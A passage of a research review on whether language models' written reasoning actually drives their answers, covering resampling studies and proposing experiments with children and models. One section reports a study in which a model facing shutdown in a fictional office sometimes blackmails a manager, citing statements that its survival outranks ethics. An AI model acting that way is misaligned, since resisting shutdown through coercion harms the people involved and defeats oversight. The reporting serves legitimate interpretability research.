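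The 85% does not show what the model could do entirely without reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas worked out a separate alteration for each question by comparing states from the model's own reasoning that led to the right answer with states that did not. That requires knowing the right answer, and the states may already contain results of that reasoning.

Switching off a model's "thinking" mode may not stop it from reasoning in writing either. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B still wrote about 2,700 tokens per competition problem with thinking switched off. After reinforcement learning in this mode, it wrote about 7,200 and its accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Resetting the part of its internal activity that distinguished the two modes removed 75% of the improvement, so most of the gain seems to have come from a return to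 its thinking-mode behavior. A test without written reasoning has to make the model's first token its answer.

### Letting the model write the replacement

Resampling avoids unnatural edits because the model writes all the text itself. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used it on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They chose ten hard maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they did the following:

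1. They cut the text just before the sentence, had the model continue 100 times, and recorded the answers.
2. They did the same with the text cut just after the sentence.
3. From the first set, they kept only the runs in which the next sentence had a different meaning from the original.
4. They compared the answers in the two sets.

This works like a randomised trial because all the runs start from the same text, and only chance in sampling the tokens determines whether the model writes the original sentence or a different one.

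To compare the answers, Bogdan and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

*D* = Σ P(*a*) log (P(*a*) / Q(*a*))

Here P(*a*) is the probability of answer *a* without the sentence, Q(*a*) is its probability with the sentence, and the sum runs over all the answers. If there is only one wrong answer, and a sentence raises the chance of the right one from 50% to 90%, *D* is 0.51. If the sentence leaves the probabilities unchanged, *D* is zero.

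Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back over earlier work affected the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. But when the test forced an early answer after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect.

One of the problems shows why the two methods disagree. The model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. At first it counted four binary digits for each of the five digits, for a total of 20, but the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In its thirteenth sentence, the model switched to converting the whole number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing an answer at that point misses the improvement, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

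Resampling has the opposite weakness because, like the measure Du and colleagues used, it assigns little importance to a line the model would nearly always write, even if the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues add that in such cases too few different sentences remain for a reliable comparison.

Bogdan and colleagues also tried to check their results by blocking later text from attending to a sentence and measuring how much that text changed. This method's links between sentences agreed only modestly with those from resampling, with an average correlation of 0.20.

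#### When the idea comes back later

A model that drops a sentence may express the same idea a few sentences later. *Thought Branches*, by many of the same researchers, deals with this by resampling each time the idea returns. It defines an idea's resilience as the number of attempts needed to get rid of it.

The main test used a fictional office in which the model handles email. It reads that a manager is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and it sometimes blackmails him. Self-preservation statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" took only one to four attempts to remove, and removing them hardly changed what the model did (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Removing its plans had a larger effect. Ordinary resampling had shown little difference between the effects of the statements and the plans, presumably because the plans kept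 reappearing.

A single chain of thought may therefore contain both by-products and steps that help determine the outcome. But this comparison is less like a randomised trial, because it selects runs by what the model wrote later. A run may contain no blackmail plan because the model was already going to do something else, and this would make the plans look more influential than they were.

*Thought Branches* also measures how much unnatural edits matter. Sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from other runs had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. When the researchers selected sentences with a similar meaning from the model's own continuations, the rate sometimes fell to zero. The contrast was weaker on maths problems, where the model continued as if the text were unchanged after 32% of its own resampled sentences and 9% of the handwritten ones. Experiments that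 change numbers in arithmetic may therefore be less affected by this problem than experiments on decisions.

Resampling can also show when a hint has made reasoning redundant. Du and colleagues asked a small Qwen3 model to judge whether people had behaved badly in everyday disputes. At least one reasoning step affected the verdict in 58% of its responses, but in only 15% when the prompt suggested a verdict. In *Thought Branches*, by contrast, a hint affected the answer gradually, through the written reasoning. The strength of the hint may explain the difference, since Du and colleagues' model gave the suggested verdict 95% of the time, which left little for its reasoning to change.

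Resampling does not solve the other two problems. Researchers can rule out a second route to the answer by hiding the original question once the model has written its reasoning, as Phan and colleagues did. They can keep the prompt from interfering by leaving the request unchanged and replacing only the text that follows it.

### First proposal: block the words, then vary difficulty and practice

The following proposed experiment would test, in both children and models, whether losing the use of words harms performance more on harder puzzles, and whether practice changes this.

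The children would be aged seven to ten, as in Lidstone and colleagues' study, and would do the same Tower of London puzzle. Each child would see a starting arrangement and a target, then press a numbered key to give the smallest number of moves needed. The models would get the arrangements as text and answer with a single number. A pretest would find the three levels of difficulty at which each child and each model gets about 90%, 75% and 60% right when free to use words. The models will probably need larger puzzles to bring their accuracy down to these levels.

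The closest thing a child has to extra tokens is extra time, so there would be three conditions:

| Condition | Children | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Words and time | Tap a foot for 20 seconds, free to talk | Write reasoning, cut off before it states the answer |
| Time only | Repeat a word for 20 seconds | Receive filler of the same length |
| Neither | Repeat a word for 5 seconds | Answer immediately |

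Every child would do all three in a random order, so that tiredness and familiarity affect each condition equally. For the models, only the text after the request would change.

Half of the children would then practise similar puzzles for two weeks, while the other half played unrelated games. One copy of each model would be trained on similar puzzles with reinforcement learning, allowed to reason and rewarded only for right answers. Another copy would get the same amount of training on something else. The children and both copies of each model would then take the test again with new puzzles.

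Two differences matter:

word benefit = accuracy with words and time − accuracy with time only

time benefit = accuracy with time only − accuracy with neither

| Reading | As puzzles get harder | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Word benefit grows, until the puzzles are too hard even with words | Models: word benefit shrinks if they learn to take the steps silently. Children: audible talk falls sooner than word benefit |
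| By-product | Both benefits stay near zero | Both stay near zero, even if the amount of talk changes |
| Extra computation | Time benefit grows and word benefit stays near zero | Time benefit shrinks if the method needs less computation |

Repeating a word blocks silent speech as well as audible speech, so the predictions for children and models differ after practice. A child who has switched to inner speech will still do worse while repeating a word, but a model that has learned to take the steps within its layers will do no worse without written reasoning.

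Suppose that before practice a model solves 92% of easy puzzles with words and 90% with time only, while on hard puzzles it solves 60% with words and 35% with time only. Words add 2 points on easy puzzles and 25 on hard ones, so the interaction between words and difficulty is 23 points. If practice raises the hard-puzzle scores to 85% and 75%, and words still add 2 points on easy puzzles, the benefit on hard puzzles falls to 10 points and the interaction to 8.

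A word benefit near zero on the hard puzzles would count against the scaffold reading, but only if the children or models still did much better than chance. A clear word benefit would count against the by-product reading. If filler or extra time restored almost none of the lost accuracy, that would count against the extra-computation reading.

Repeating a word might distract children more than tapping does, especially on hard puzzles, and this would produce the same results that the scaffold reading predicts. Researchers could check for this with an equally hard picture-matching task that does not seem to need words. The harder puzzles must also have more steps to keep in mind, because harder sums did not increase the effect of repeating words in Emerson and Miyake's study.

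#### Work that has already covered part of this

Studies that Liang, Tay and Dennis cite found that people of various ages talk to themselves more when they start a difficult task and less as they get better at it. Counts like these show when people talk to themselves, but not how much worse they would do at the task if they stopped.

In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of practice on language models. They trained models to reason before acting in simulated household tasks, science experiments and software tasks. At each stage of training, they compared the actions the models chose after reasoning with those they chose immediately. Both improved together, and in the household tasks the advantage of reasoning first stayed about the same.

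Liu, Wang and colleagues also replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning that supported a different action. Later versions of the models were more likely to ignore it and choose the action they would have chosen without reasoning. So training improved the choices the models made without reasoning and made the models harder to sway, but reasoning remained useful. They did not vary difficulty, and the prompts contained long histories that often narrowed down the next action. On tasks with shorter prompts, agreement between choices made with and without reasoning increased little with training.

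*The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a similar comparison with a chess model that reasons in vectors instead of words. Altering these vectors gave no sign that the model relied on their content, either before or after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning seems to have improved the model in other ways, which suggests that training can raise performance without making intermediate steps more useful.

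### Second proposal: teach with writing, then take it away

Liu, Wang and colleagues had no group of models that learned from actions alone, so the silent improvement may have had nothing to do with practice at reasoning. The second proposal would fill this gap with four groups of otherwise identical models:

| Group | First stage of training | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Questions and answers | The same |
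| Real reasoning | Correct steps before each answer | Remove the steps gradually |
| Swapped reasoning | Steps from a different problem before each answer | Remove the steps gradually |
| Filler | Dots before each answer | Remove the dots gradually |

All the models would start from the same weights and see the same problems. Examples with reasoning are longer and take more computation, so the experiment would need two answers-only groups, one matched to the others on the number of examples and one on total computation. The starting model should have had no training in reasoning, because reasoning patterns it had already learned might otherwise return, as they did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Each group would need perhaps ten training runs, since chance can affect whether a small model learns a good method.

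Before removing the written reasoning, researchers would alter single steps to see whether the models were using them. After removing it, they would have every model answer immediately on three sets of new problems: one like the training problems, one with longer problems, and one with a different mix of inputs. Good tasks would be multiplication, the cups problem, and school word problems, which do not all follow one method.

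If the real-reasoning group did best, the content of the steps must have taught the models something they could use silently. This would count against the extra-computation reading, which predicts that swapped reasoning and filler would work just as well. It would not fully refute the by-product reading, because the steps could have helped the models learn without affecting their answers at the time. But if altering a step before the steps were removed had also changed the answer in the predicted way, the by-product reading would be hard to defend for that task.

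If the real-reasoning group did no better than the answers-only groups, this would count against the idea that models internalise their written steps. The scaffold reading could still be right, since a model might benefit from written steps every time and never learn to do without them.

#### Work that comes closest

Deng and colleagues already ran the first two groups, but they did not include groups with swapped reasoning or filler, so their result does not show how much of the advantage came from the content of the steps.

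Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison in *Learning through Internalization*, using tasks where a model has to track a changing state. These included rearrangements of three items, which is the cups problem with three cups. They used transformers with as few as four layers and problems of 15 to 25 steps. With the number of parameters fixed, wide models learned to do without the written steps more reliably than deep ones. If a model did the work of each written step in a separate layer, depth should have helped more. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the models may instead find shortcuts that handle many steps in parallel.

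As the models learned to write fewer steps, they often did worse on inputs drawn from a different mix than the training examples. A test that used only familiar kinds of problem would not have shown this, so the proposal includes unfamiliar ones.

How researchers combine reasoning with answers during training also matters. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compared several methods of training on explanations with training on the correct labels alone, and only one method was consistently better. If the real-reasoning group showed no advantage, researchers would therefore need to try other training methods before concluding that the models had learned nothing from the written steps.
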